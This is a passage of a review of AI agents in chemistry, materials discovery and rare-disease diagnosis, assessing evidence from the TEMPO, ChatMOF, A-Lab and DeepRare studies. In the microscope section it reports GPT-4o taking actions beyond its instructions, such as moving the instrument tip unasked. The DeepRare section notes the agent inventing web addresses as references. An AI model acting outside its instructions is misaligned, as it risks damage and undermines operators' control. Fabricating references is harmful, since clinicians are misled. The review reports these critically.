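Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues report the chemistry in *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*. The laboratory combined 12 sulfonamides with 8 boronic acids, making 96 pairs, one for each well of a standard plate. It tested every pair under 53 sets of conditions in the first round (5,088 reactions) and 52 in the second (4,992). An OT-2, the same model of pipetting robot that Coscientist used, mixed less than 30 microlitres in each well.

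The first round compared ten oxidants. At the same copper loading, the best conditions without an added oxidant gave a mean yield of 12.2%, and the best with TEMPO gave 19.6%. Most of the other oxidants made the reaction worse, apparently by destroying the boronic acid. Comparing the best results with TEMPO and with no oxidant was reasonably fair, since each option appeared in six of the 53 sets of conditions.

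GPT-5.4 analysed these results and proposed a second round that focused on TEMPO. The best conditions used ten molecules of TEMPO and one copper atom for every five molecules of sulfonamide.

| Second round, 96 pairs | Without added oxidant | With TEMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean yield | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Reactions with a yield above 30% | 15.6% | 37.5% |

The average yield rose for seven of the eight boronic acids and ten of the twelve sulfonamides. A cheaper relative, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, worked nearly as well and is easier to wash out of the product.

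Choosing the best of 52 conditions and reporting its score from the same data tends to exaggerate the benefit, because the top score is partly due to luck. Here the exaggeration is probably small, because each score averages 96 reactions and yields generally rose with the amount of TEMPO, which luck would not explain. The improved reaction is still not very good, since more than 60% of the pairs had yields below 30%. Yields do tend to be lower at this tiny scale than in a flask, according to Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*).

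Outsiders can't fully check these numbers. The laboratory estimated yields from how much light each product absorbs, using predicted absorption values. The preprint's supporting information omits the prediction and estimation methods as confidential, and Byrski told Buntz there were no plans to release the raw data. These omissions cast more doubt on the absolute yields than on the benefit of TEMPO, because each comparison involves the same product with and without TEMPO, and an error in its predicted absorption would affect both measurements in the same proportion.

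### Repeating the reactions by hand

Chemists then repeated 14 pairs at a larger scale. TEMPO gave more product in 11 of them, and more than twice as much in eight.

The 14 pairs came from two tests. In the first, the team took four pairs that had done well with TEMPO in the robot screen, so TEMPO was more likely to succeed. The control reactions used four times as much copper, because that had worked best without TEMPO. Purified yields were higher with TEMPO for three of the four pairs (33% versus 10%, 59% versus 27% and 99% versus 36%) and lower for the fourth (42% versus 49%).

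The second test is more convincing because nine of its ten boronic acids had not appeared in the robot screen. Both versions used the same amount of copper, and adding TEMPO gave more product in eight of the ten reactions. It helped with all seven electron-poor boronic acids, whose rings carry groups that draw electrons away, but with only one of the three others. A chemist could therefore use the result to predict where TEMPO is worth trying. The experiments do not show why TEMPO works, and no independent laboratory had reproduced the result when OpenAI published it.

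OpenAI reports that experiments confirmed two of the other three proposals and disproved the third, OAI-M1-01. Three successes out of four is a high rate for exploratory research, but chemists chose these four from the top of a list of thousands that the model had ranked. The rate would be more informative if the laboratory had also tested a few proposals drawn at random from the rest of the list. Nobody can tell how much of the success came from the model's ideas, its ranking or the chemists' choices.

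### What people did

OpenAI, Jastrzębski and Byrski describe the human work in similar terms. People did the following:

- They wrote the prompts, including the general research directions and the criteria for ranking proposals.
- They reviewed the best proposals after each phase and told the model what to keep or explore further.
- They chose the four proposals to test and gave the final permission for the experiments.
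- They corrected some experimental details. The largest correction was to avoid the solvent DMSO, which might have reacted with the stronger oxidants.
- They prepared reagents and supplies and helped with basic laboratory work.
- They repeated the selected reactions by hand.
- They wrote the paper.

GPT-5.4 chose primary sulfonamides, proposed the oxidants, analysed the data and suggested the second round. Maria turned the plans into detailed instructions, ran the reactions and processed the measurements. The project took three months, from the first prompt on 4 March to sharing the results with outside experts on 4 June.

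The chemists who prompted GPT-5.4 named a type of reaction to improve, and Jastrzębski gives the goal as improving the Chan–Lam coupling for large-scale manufacturing. Within that goal, GPT-5.4 chose the class of molecules and the kind of additive. On its home page, *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, Molecule.one describes the AI as having picked the research area, which is true only in this narrow sense. GPT-5.4 still had a much wider choice than Coscientist had when it picked from a table of known yields.

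The project provides less evidence about how well the system learns from results. There were only two rounds, so the system could change direction only once. In the second round it studied the oxidant that had clearly performed best in the first, as almost any chemist or statistical method would have done.

### The missing comparison with other additives

The preprint compares TEMPO with nine other oxidants, with some of its chemical relatives and with no added oxidant. It doesn't compare the model's suggestions with additives chosen by chemists or picked at random. The experiments therefore show that TEMPO improves this reaction, but not that GPT-5.4 is better than a chemist at finding additives.

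A chemist might well have included TEMPO. Rzymkowski and colleagues point out that the chemist Patrick Lam and his co-workers tried it in their early work on the reaction, where it occasionally did better than oxygen. Rzymkowski's team found only two later studies that deliberately used it to develop the method. The new work tested TEMPO broadly and showed that it helps primary sulfonamides. According to OpenAI, four outside chemists agreed that this result was novel and worth sharing. Most likely, nobody had run such a broad test earlier because nobody thought it worth the effort. A laboratory that can run 5,000 reactions in a round can more easily test unlikely options.

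The missing comparison could have included ten other additives, five suggested by chemists and five drawn at random from a list of suitable compounds. Testing each on all 96 pairs would have added 960 reactions, less than a tenth of the total. If TEMPO had beaten all ten, that would have been good evidence that the model's suggestion was unusually valuable. If several had done as well as TEMPO, the success would have been due mostly to the large number of experiments.

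### The Google DeepMind and Molecule.one process

Five months later, Molecule.one announced a second discovery, this time with Google DeepMind. The two companies used Gemini 4 Argon and a robotic laboratory to find and validate a new chemical reaction in 31 days, as Fraga (2026) reports in *Gemini e laboratório robótico descobrem nova reação química em apenas 31 dias*. They call the process G-M1-001-RA.

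This result is more ambitious than the TEMPO discovery, which improved a reaction that chemists had used for decades. According to the trade article *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* (2026), the products are molecular frameworks that could be useful in drugs, and most don't appear in that exact form in two large catalogues, Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0. A reaction that produces new frameworks lets drug makers test molecules they would otherwise overlook.

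Absence from a catalogue is only a rough measure of novelty, though. An unlisted molecule can be closely related to a listed one, and it can be new without being useful. A better test would be whether other chemists can run the process with their own starting materials and whether they prefer it to existing ways of making similar molecules.

The 31 days are also not directly comparable with the three months of the OpenAI project. The three months included time spent producing a paper and sharing the results with outside experts, and the two projects involved different chemistry. Molecule.one also began the second project with experience from the first. The shorter time therefore doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon is three times as fast as GPT-5.4.

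The partners also describe this work as near-autonomous. The OpenAI project was described the same way, though people did a good deal of selecting and correcting, so the term doesn't establish that the second system needed less help. Comparing the two systems would require knowing how many proposals people rejected, what they changed in the plans and which experiments they repeated by hand.

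## Designing and making materials

Materials design usually starts from a desired property, such as absorbing a certain wavelength of light or storing a lot of hydrogen, whereas a chemist trying to improve a reaction's yield must already know which product to measure. The agent has to propose a composition or structure, predict its properties, find a way to make it and identify what the laboratory made.

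Measuring the mass was reasonable evidence that the product was DEET, because chemists know what the reaction gives. A new material has no reference sample to compare it with. If it performs badly, the idea may have been poor, the prediction may have been wrong, or the laboratory may have made something else. Solids are even harder to check, because their properties depend on both which atoms they contain and how those atoms are arranged. Diamond and graphite, for example, are both pure carbon.

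### ChemCrow's dye

Bran and colleagues tried the whole sequence with a chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light at particular wavelengths, as dyes do. A user gave ChemCrow data on candidate molecules and asked for one that absorbs most strongly at 369 nanometres (nm), in the near ultraviolet. ChemCrow cleaned the data, trained a random forest (a statistical model that averages many decision trees) and used it to pick a molecule. The molecule absorbed most strongly at 336 nm.

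Bran and colleagues say that the molecule, which missed the 369 nm absorption target by 33 nm, has "approximately the desired property". The miss would probably be a failure for someone who needs to block light at exactly 369 nm, although absorption bands are often wide enough that the molecule would still absorb some of it. It may be fine for someone who just wants a new ultraviolet absorber. The paper sets no tolerance, so the result can't be judged by the user's own standard.

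The target may also have been easy to hit by chance. If the candidates' absorption peaks were spread evenly between 300 and 450 nm, a random pick would land within 33 nm of the target 44% of the time. A fair test would compare several of ChemCrow's picks with random ones from the same list. The dye shows that an agent can get from a spreadsheet to a real molecule, but it is weak evidence that the agent can design one to a specification.

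Identifying the dye took more work than identifying ChemCrow's other products. According to the preprint by Bran and colleagues, the dye was made in two steps in ordinary flasks, not on IBM's robot. The preprint lists a calculated mass of 422.52 and a measured mass of 422.14. These differ because the calculated figure uses average atomic weights, while a mass spectrometer separates molecules that contain different isotopes. With the most common isotopes, the expected mass is also 422.14, so an agent that compared only the two published figures might reject the right product.

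The team also used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which gives a signal for each hydrogen or carbon atom that depends on its surroundings. The signals fit the proposed structure but don't show which of two possible shapes a double bond in the molecule has. The two shapes usually absorb at different wavelengths, but the published list merges the signals of the two hydrogens on that bond with those of 11 others. The reaction normally gives the shape the team reports, so they are probably right.

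### Proposing structures and predicting properties

Much of the work on materials agents concerns metal–organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals in which organic molecules called linkers join metal atoms. Some MOFs store gases in their pores, and others collect water from dry air. Chemists could never make every possible MOF because there are too many combinations of metals and linkers.

*ChatMOF* (Kang and Kim, 2024) describes a GPT-4 agent that can search for existing metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), predict their properties and generate new ones. It searches by writing Python code that looks through tables of known MOFs. To predict a property, it selects a version of MOFTransformer, a model trained on a million hypothetical MOFs and then tuned for that property. The agent also has to interpret the output correctly. For example, the version that predicts how fast hydrogen moves through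 a MOF returns logarithms, which the agent must convert before answering.

ChatMOF generates MOFs with a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of good candidates to look for better ones. A language model can do the combining because a short line of text can describe a MOF by the shape of its network and its building blocks. For instance, the well-known MOF HKUST-1 is written as tbo+N17+N10. GPT-4 reads up to 100 "parents" and writes "children" that recombine their parts. Ordinary software then builds the structures, and MOFTransformer scores them. The best become parents for the next round, and the process runs for three rounds.

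When asked for the largest surface area, ChatMOF raised the average from 3,748 to 5,554 square metres per gram. For the best structure, MOFTransformer predicted 6,411, which was 16% below the directly calculated value of 7,648. A second test set a target of 500 cubic centimetres of stored hydrogen per cubic centimetre of MOF. The best candidate was predicted to store 499.998 and stored 495.8 in simulation. Kang and Kim checked these designs only by simulation, so it isn't known whether anyone could make them.

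GPT-4 was not very good at the recombining step. It was supposed to write 100 children for each network shape but usually wrote about 60, and around 30% of them duplicated a parent. Conventional code produces the exact number without repeats and can handle over 100,000 structures per round. GPT-4 was more useful for turning a plain-English request into a target the algorithm could use.

Kang and Kim report that ChatMOF was 87.5% accurate at generating materials, but they tested this on only ten questions. ChatMOF got seven right and one wrong, and the calculation leaves out the other two, where it exceeded the model's text limit. The reported accuracies of 96.9% for searching and 95.7% for predicting also exclude such failures. Out of 100 questions for each task, ChatMOF got 93 right for searching and 90 for predicting. An answer counted as right if the agent's steps were logical, so these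 scores don't measure whether the predictions or designs were good.

MOFGen is a larger system, and its developers synthesised some of its designs. A language model proposes compositions, and a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a structure, generates crystal structures from them. Quantum-mechanical calculations then filter out poor candidates, and expert rules and machine learning are used to select those that a laboratory could make. The preprint, *System of Agentic AI for the Discovery of Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2025), reports five successful syntheses, while the journal version, *System of agentic AI for the discovery of metal–organic frameworks*, reports four. Both numbers are tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of structures that MOFGen generated. This gap is typical of the field. According to *The Rise of Generative AI for Metal-Organic Framework Design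 and Synthesis* (2025), researchers still do most of the experimental checking by hand and test only a limited subset of the candidates.

Laboratories can make so few candidate materials that they need good simulations to choose among them. Setting up a simulation usually takes a specialist, but agents may be able to do it. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) announces a group of agents that runs a complex simulation method from start to finish. The agents are meant to make the method easier, so that many more scientists can use it.

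*MDCrow* describes a similar agent with over 40 tools for molecular dynamics, a method that simulates how atoms move. The agent completed 72% of its test tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with Llama 405B, an openly available model. A language model that had only Python and the necessary software packages completed 28%, although newer models can probably do more without specialised tools. People had to assess the results by hand, which is a problem for anyone running thousands of simulations.

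A simulation can run without errors and still give the wrong answer if its values for the forces between atoms are wrong. Full quantum calculations are accurate but slow, so researchers increasingly use machine-learned approximations. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* discusses a test of eight such approximations on 36,718 crystal surfaces, in which some rare but very large errors were not apparent from the average scores. Most of the training data describe the insides of crystals, whereas catalysts work at surfaces. Rare errors are especially damaging when an agent ranks thousands of candidates, because a poor material with a greatly overestimated score will rank at the top.

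### Finding conditions that work

Once a material has been designed, a model trained on published recipes can suggest conditions for making it, but the model's scores may be misleading. Yang, Chen and Evans (2025), in *Large language models in materials science and the need for open-source approaches*, trained open models to recommend conditions for making MOFs and matched the median score that another group had reported for GPT-4o. They then noticed that a few common answers dominated the dataset, so a model could score well by memorising them. A model could also earn part of the score by repeating the ingredients given in the question.

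Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Research Group for Optimizing the Crystallinity of MOFs and COFs*, tested reaction conditions in the laboratory. They set up seven assistants based on GPT-4, each with its own prompt and job, such as searching the literature, writing code, operating a robot or designing equipment to 3D-print. One assistant wrote a Bayesian optimisation program, and this program, rather than the assistants, chose the experiments by setting the amounts of metal, base and water, the reaction time and the temperature.

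For a framework called MOF-321, these settings could be combined in about 6.1 million ways. The team tested 120 combinations, first 12 chosen at random and then 36 rounds of three. They heated the mixtures with microwaves, which is much faster than conventional heating, so the reactions took a little over four days in total.

The team gave the program a crystallinity index to maximise. When X-rays pass through a powder, regularly spaced layers of atoms scatter them strongly at certain angles, which produces a pattern of peaks. Well-ordered crystals give tall, narrow peaks, so the index is the height of the main peak divided by its width at half that height.

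This index is quick to measure, but a high value doesn't guarantee what the team wanted, a material with open pores that takes up a lot of water. A sample can have an excellent peak even if unused linker is blocking its pores or it contains a second substance. Zheng and colleagues found that all the samples with high water uptake had a high index, but so did some that didn't take up much water. They therefore used the index to narrow down the conditions and then measured the porosity of the promising samples.

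They did the same for MOF-322, a new framework, and COF-323, a metal-free porous crystal. The table gives the best surface areas in square metres per gram.

| Framework | Experiments | Best surface area | Theoretical maximum | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOF-321 | 120 | 1,875 | 2,025 | 93% |
| MOF-322 | 120 | 1,584 | 1,686 | 94% |
| COF-323 | 82 | 1,459 | 1,550 | 94% |

These results are strong, since blocked pores or large amounts of impurities would normally lower the surface area. Earlier samples of COF-323 had reached only 23–47% of the maximum. The best conditions for MOF-321 sometimes worked badly for MOF-322, so copying a recipe from a similar material would not have been reliable.

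How much the assistants contributed is less clear. Zheng and colleagues say that their system lets one researcher match a team's productivity, but they did not compare it with a team. For the two MOFs, they compare the optimiser's choices with the 12 initial random experiments, most of which produced little or no crystalline material. A chemist who knew similar frameworks would probably have beaten the random experiments too. The researchers also describe the system as "not yet fully automated".

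A more recent platform, CRESt (Copilot for Real-world Experimental Scientists), gives language models a larger part in choosing experiments. Zhang and colleagues presented it in *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery* (2025). It searches for electrocatalysts, which speed up the reactions in devices such as fuel cells. According to *Advancing Lithium–Oxygen Batteries*, CRESt combines chemical compositions, text and images, and uses "knowledge-assisted" Bayesian optimisation.

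The knowledge comes partly from published papers. CRESt represents each possible recipe as a vector based on information in the literature about its ingredients. As with solvents, an optimiser could not tell from simple labels which elements are alike. The system reduces the vectors to the few dimensions that matter most, searches this smaller space with Bayesian optimisation, and updates the space with new results and comments from researchers.

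In three months, CRESt explored more than 900 chemistries and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests. The best catalyst contained eight elements and worked in a fuel cell that runs on formate, a simple salt. It delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Replacing palladium with cheaper metals raises power per dollar, as does making the catalyst more active, so this figure does not mean the catalyst is 9.3 times as active.

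One advantage of searching for an electrocatalyst is that the laboratory can directly measure the property it wants. It can tell that one catalyst produces more power than another without knowing exactly how the eight elements are arranged. But if a second laboratory gets a worse result from the same recipe, someone will have to find out how the two materials differ.

### Identifying the product and the A-Lab dispute

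Researchers trying to make a new compound must identify the product to know whether they succeeded. Identification was the central issue in the dispute over A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 2023, its team announced that the lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds, out of 58 targets, in 17 days.

In A-Lab, models trained on published recipes suggested the first attempts, and an algorithm based on thermodynamics revised the ones that failed. A-Lab was not a language-model agent in this report's sense, because no general-purpose language model interpreted the results and chose the next step. But agents that make materials face the same problem of establishing whether a product contains the target. A-Lab's robots took an X-ray pattern of each powder, and its software analysed the pattern to make that judgement.

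That judgement relies on Rietveld refinement, in which the software adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. This is difficult when a powder contains several substances with overlapping peaks. Even when the fit is good, a different structure may fit equally well.

Disorder makes the product even harder to identify. Suppose the target is a crystal in which two metals occupy alternating positions. In the furnace, they may instead spread randomly over those positions. The product then has the same composition as the target and nearly the same X-ray pattern. The ordered crystal should give a few extra peaks, but these are often weak, and almost invisible if the two metals have similar numbers of electrons. Chemists may have known the disordered version for decades.

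In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined A-Lab's reported successes. They concluded that two-thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. They also found errors in the automated X-ray analysis and judged that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve, not to claim that it performs as well as experienced people. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement. His reply is a reasonable defence of the robotics, which ran for 17 days and produced many crystalline powders, but it does little to support the claim of novelty, because that claim depends on the refinement.

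The review *Linking Synthetic Materials Chemistry to Electrocatalytic Performance* still repeats the original claim, citing the 41 "previously unreported" compounds as a sign of how much AI-guided synthesis can do. An agent that searches the literature could easily find the claim without the critique.

A laboratory can reduce this risk by having its software compare each pattern with known compounds and disordered structures as well as with the target. Neutron diffraction can distinguish some elements that are hard to tell apart with X-rays, although few laboratories have easy access to it. The laboratory should also ask a crystallographer to check the fit before announcing a new compound. The check takes far less time than making the compound, and one person could keep up with a system that makes only a few new compounds a day.

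### Agents that operate microscopes

Agents can also run the instruments that measure a material. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) tested this on an atomic force microscope, which moves a very fine tip over a surface to map its height and friction. Their system, AILA, has a planner that assigns work to two agents, one that writes Python code to control the microscope and one that analyses the images.

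The team wrote 100 tasks, from basic operations to procedures with several steps, and ran each three times on the real equipment. The table shows how many of the 300 trials failed and the most common cause.

| Model | Failed trials | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | Faulty code (21.7% of trials) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.6% | Giving the task to the wrong agent (28.3%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.6% | Faulty code (32.0%) |
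| GPT-3.5 | 66.6% | Faulty code (32.0%) |

GPT-4o succeeded in all three trials on 65% of the tasks, although Claude had done better than the other models on written questions about materials. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models write much better code, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

Failure to follow instructions may be a more persistent kind of error. GPT-4o made this error in 5.7% of trials, and in some of these it did more than it was asked. In one case, the team told it only to change the cantilever, the small arm that holds the tip, but it also moved the tip, which could have damaged the equipment. In another, it was asked to take an image and calculate the friction but carried out extra actions. Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking" and suggest that the models may act from memory instead of following the instructions.

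Sleepwalking is hard to detect from results alone, because the final answer can still be correct. It doesn't come from a lack of skill, since the code for the extra action has to work. Better programming ability won't necessarily fix it, and might make it more common by letting more of the unwanted actions succeed.

Mandal and colleagues responded by withholding AILA's access to the documentation for critical operations, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, where a small coding mistake could seriously damage the microscope. They also stopped AILA from installing software. These precautions are sensible, but they would not have prevented the unrequested tip movement, because controlling the tip counts as a general operation. A model could also still produce a withheld command if its training data included it. It would be safer for the program between the agent and the microscope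 to reject any command that the current task doesn't need.

AILA did complete some useful experiments. It took 45 images while tuning the microscope's settings, and afterwards scans of the same surface in opposite directions agreed much better. It also located a flake of graphene, which is carbon in sheets one atom thick, and estimated the number of layers from the flake's height. But GPT-4o was sensitive to the wording of the request, and longer, more detailed prompts made it more reliable.

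Another option is to limit the model to particular decisions. *Experiment automation agents* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Argonne that controls microscopy experiments and can interpret images as well as text. In some workflows the agent makes every decision, while in others a fixed program runs the experiment and calls the model only at certain points. In a fixed workflow, the model might judge whether an image is in focus, but it cannot decide to move the sample.

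### How much is still proof of concept

*Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* says that language models can extract knowledge from papers and coordinate other software, but questions whether they can work out how a reaction happens, predict its rate or generalise to unfamiliar materials. For example, a model may propose a reaction pathway that sounds plausible but is thermodynamically impossible, so the review recommends checking such proposals with physics-based calculations.

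The review concludes that most catalyst studies are still demonstrations, and the same is true of most work on other materials. ChatMOF never reached the laboratory, and in Zheng and colleagues' project a conventional optimiser chose the conditions. CRESt is the strongest counterexample because it took a catalyst to a working fuel cell, but that result alone doesn't show how much the language model helped. Showing that would require repeating the search without the knowledge from the literature, using the same robots and number of tests.

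Other laboratories must also be able to repeat the work. Yang and colleagues found that most studies of language models in materials science don't give enough detail to reproduce the experiments. For a new material, the minimum would be the full recipe, the raw X-ray data, the failed attempts and the agent's log. With these, another group could make the material and check its identity without rebuilding the agent.

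## Ranking genes for disease and for experiments

Biologists, like materials scientists, have far more candidates than they can test. Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes, and an agent may have to rank them for either of two purposes. The first is to find the gene behind one patient's disease. There is usually a single right answer, and a wrong one can lead to the wrong treatment. The second is to choose which genes a cell laboratory should switch off in its next experiment. Hundreds of genes may be worth finding, and a wrong guess wastes only a small part of the experiment.

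GeneGPT searched by a disease's name. A doctor who has only a patient's symptoms and DNA cannot do that, nor can laboratory researchers who know only the effect they want to produce.

### Scoring a ranked list

Top-k recall is the share of cases in which the right answer is among the first k on the list. Suppose a program ranks genes for four patients. The correct gene is first on one patient's list, third on the second patient's, twelfth on the third patient's and missing from the fourth patient's. The program's top-1 recall, also written Recall@1, is 25%, and its top-10 recall is 50%.

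Mean reciprocal rank uses the exact positions. It divides 1 by the rank of each true gene, counts a missing gene as zero and takes the average:

(1 + 1/3 + 1/12 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.35

Under reciprocal rank, moving the correct gene from second place to first adds 0.5 to a patient's score, while moving it from twelfth to eleventh adds less than 0.01. This measure suits a laboratory that can follow up only one or two genes. Top-10 recall, which counts first and tenth place equally, is more informative for a doctor who will read about ten candidates.

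A score means little without the number of candidates. A program that ranks genes at random will put the right one in the top ten one time in five if there are 50 candidates, but about one time in 1,900 if it ranks all 19,000 genes.

### How Exomiser ranks a patient's genes

Genetic testing for a rare disease often covers the exome, the parts of a person's DNA that code for proteins. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a typical sequencing report can contain hundreds of candidate variants, places where the patient's DNA differs from the usual sequence. Most are harmless. Exomiser, a widely used conventional program, ranks the genes containing these variants by combining two kinds of evidence.

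Exomiser ranks genes partly by the variants a patient carries. It favours rare variants that would badly damage the protein, because a variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a severe rare disease. It also considers inheritance. If a disease appears only when both copies of a gene are faulty, a patient with one faulty copy doesn't fit that inheritance pattern.

The other is the match between the gene and the symptoms. Doctors record symptoms with the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary arranged as a tree, in which "focal seizure" is a kind of "seizure". The tree lets a program give partial credit when the patient's symptom and the textbook symptom are related but not identical. Exomiser compares the patient's terms with those of the diseases each gene is known to cause. It can also use networks of related genes to give some credit to a gene with no known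 disease if its neighbours cause similar symptoms.

Suppose a child has seizures and an unusually small head. One gene has a variant that destroys its protein, but the gene is known only for causing an eye disease. A second gene has a somewhat less damaging variant, and faults in this gene cause both of the child's symptoms. Exomiser would probably rank the second gene higher because that gene scores well on both variant damage and symptom match.

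### Early comparisons with language models

The first large tests gave language models only the symptoms. In *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2024) used data from 276 people whose disease gene was already known. GPT-4's list included the right gene 17.0% of the time when they asked for 50 candidates and 13.9% of the time when they asked for ten. The extra 40 guesses hardly helped, so GPT-4 tended to name the right gene early if it named it at all.

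On a part of the set drawn from published case studies, GPT-4's top-10 recall was 24.3%, against 35.3% for Phen2Gene, a conventional program that also uses only symptoms. The gap was wider for the top 50 genes, at 29.5% against 55.3%. When Kim and colleagues added retrieved HPO documents to GPT-4's prompt, its accuracy fell, apparently because the search returned the wrong documents.

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, ran a much larger comparison on 5,213 published cases of 378 genetic diseases. They asked for diseases instead of genes, which changes the task. Any of at least 22 genes can cause Bardet–Biedl syndrome, so a system can get the disease right without knowing the gene. The gene LMNA is linked to 11 diseases, so knowing the gene may not be enough to identify the disease.

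Using only symptoms, Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Exomiser ranked the right disease in the top ten in 58.5% of cases, compared with 36.8% for o1-preview.

Some of the researchers belong to the Monarch Initiative, which develops Exomiser, and its disease database may draw on some of the same published reports. The language models may also have been trained on those reports, so it is hard to tell whether this helped Exomiser or the language models more. The gap is large enough that it probably reflected a real difference at the time. The journal version appeared in February 2026, but o1-preview dates from September 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

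The symptoms-only test also left out Exomiser's main advantage, its use of the patient's DNA. Reese and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Exomiser had both symptoms and DNA for 4,877 solved cases from Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project. It ranked the right gene first in 82.6% of cases and in the top ten in 93.6%. These were different patients, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the DNA, but a language model without variant data clearly had a much harder task than the one doctors usually need done.

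### DeepRare

Newer systems use the conventional tools instead of competing with them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, describe DeepRare, an agent with more than 40 tools, one of which is Exomiser. *Nature* published the work in February 2026. DeepRare ranks diseases and handles a case as follows:

1. It converts the doctor's notes into HPO terms.
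2. It searches the web and a collection of earlier cases for similar patients, and runs several diagnostic programs on the symptoms.
3. A language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, drafts a list of possible diseases.
4. If the patient's exome is available, other software ranks the variants, and the model revises its list.
5. The agent looks up each disease on the list and decides whether it still fits. If none does, it goes back and collects more evidence.

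Given only symptoms, DeepRare averaged 57.2% top-1 recall across its test sets, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning came second at 33.4%. DeepRare's recall was 78% on 40 cases from research papers but 29% on 1,875 records from a Boston hospital. Patients in papers tend to have typical, well-described symptoms, and an agent that searches the web may also find a published case that resembles the one it is diagnosing. The hospital records are therefore a better guide to ordinary use.

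Two Chinese hospitals supplied exomes as well. The table gives top-1 recall in per cent.

| Hospital | Cases | DeepRare, symptoms only | Exomiser, symptoms and exome | DeepRare, symptoms and exome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, Shanghai | 168 | 39.9 | 55.9 | 69.1 |
| Hunan Children's | 162 | 33.3 | 58.0 | 63.6 |

DeepRare without exome data did much worse than Exomiser with it. When DeepRare also had the exome, it got about 22 more patients right than Exomiser in Shanghai and about nine more in Hunan, though the Hunan difference is small enough that it could be partly due to chance. Exomiser is one of DeepRare's components, so these gains come from the rest of the agent.

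Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five doctors, each with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases, on 163 cases from Xinhua. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 64.4% of cases, compared with an average of 54.6% for the doctors. The doctors could use search engines but not AI tools. DeepRare and the doctors saw only a list of symptom terms taken from outpatient notes. DeepRare normally works from such lists, whereas doctors in a clinic can also examine patients and ask them questions.

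Three specialists classified 200 cases in which DeepRare left the right disease out of its top five. In 41% of them, the agent had given the wrong weight to a symptom, for example by treating a common blood-test result as more telling than a rare one. In another 38.5%, it had picked a disease that looks almost the same as the right one. Few of the mistakes were simple errors of fact. When two diseases look alike, the listed symptoms may fit both equally well, and then better reasoning won't help and the doctor needs a DNA test or another symptom to tell them apart.

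Ten doctors reviewed DeepRare's references in 180 cases, judging whether each was reliable and relevant to the diagnosis. The abstract reports the result as 95.4% expert agreement with DeepRare's reasoning chains, but good references don't guarantee that the argument connecting them is sound. Some of the rejected references were web addresses that DeepRare had made up. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a short comment on the *Nature* paper, welcomes the approach but adds that its clinical impact "remains to be proven".

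### Other rankers from 2026

*RareCollab* (2026) describes a system that ranks candidates for patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for cases that other doctors could not solve. Its top-1, top-5 and top-10 recall were 20–27% higher than Exomiser's and 9–11% higher than those of AI-MARRVEL, a newer program that uses machine learning. In a harder test that restricted the databases, its top-1 recall was 39% and top-10 recall was 79%, so only about half of the correct answers in the top ten were ranked first.

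LA-MARRVEL raised top-1 recall by 12–15 percentage points over established gene rankers. Lee, Yao and colleagues (2026) attribute this gain mainly to the prompt, which lists the patient's symptoms and those of each candidate disease in a structured form instead of giving only the disease's name. The model can then compare the two descriptions and relies less on what it learned about the disease in training.

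When a patient's record is missing symptoms, HPOQuest suggests what the doctor should ask next. It keeps a probability for each disease, picks an informative question and updates the ranking when the doctor confirms a symptom. In *HPOQuest*, Zaripova, Navab and colleagues (2026) report that this raised top-1 recall by up to 30 percentage points for patients whose records initially listed only a few symptoms. Such questions could help with DeepRare's lookalike diseases, at least when the two diseases differ in an unrecorded symptom.

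### Famous genes, list order and invented names

Language models favour genes that researchers have written a lot about. In Kim and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 put FOXG1, a gene involved in brain development, in its top ten in 22% of experiments, although FOXG1 was not the correct gene for any patient. TAF1 was the correct gene for 14 patients, but neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 ever named it. TAF1 had about 10,000 hits on Google Scholar, compared with 424,000 for the cancer gene TP53.

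Conventional programs found TAF1 almost every time. This may be partly because their databases could include the one published article from which all 14 patients came. How well known a gene is doesn't fully explain the models' results, since some models did well on CDKL5, which has even fewer hits than TAF1.

A mild preference for well-studied genes is reasonable, since researchers often study a gene because it causes disease. The preference does most harm in programmes for undiagnosed diseases, where patients most need help, because doctors have usually ruled out the well-studied genes by the time a patient gets there.

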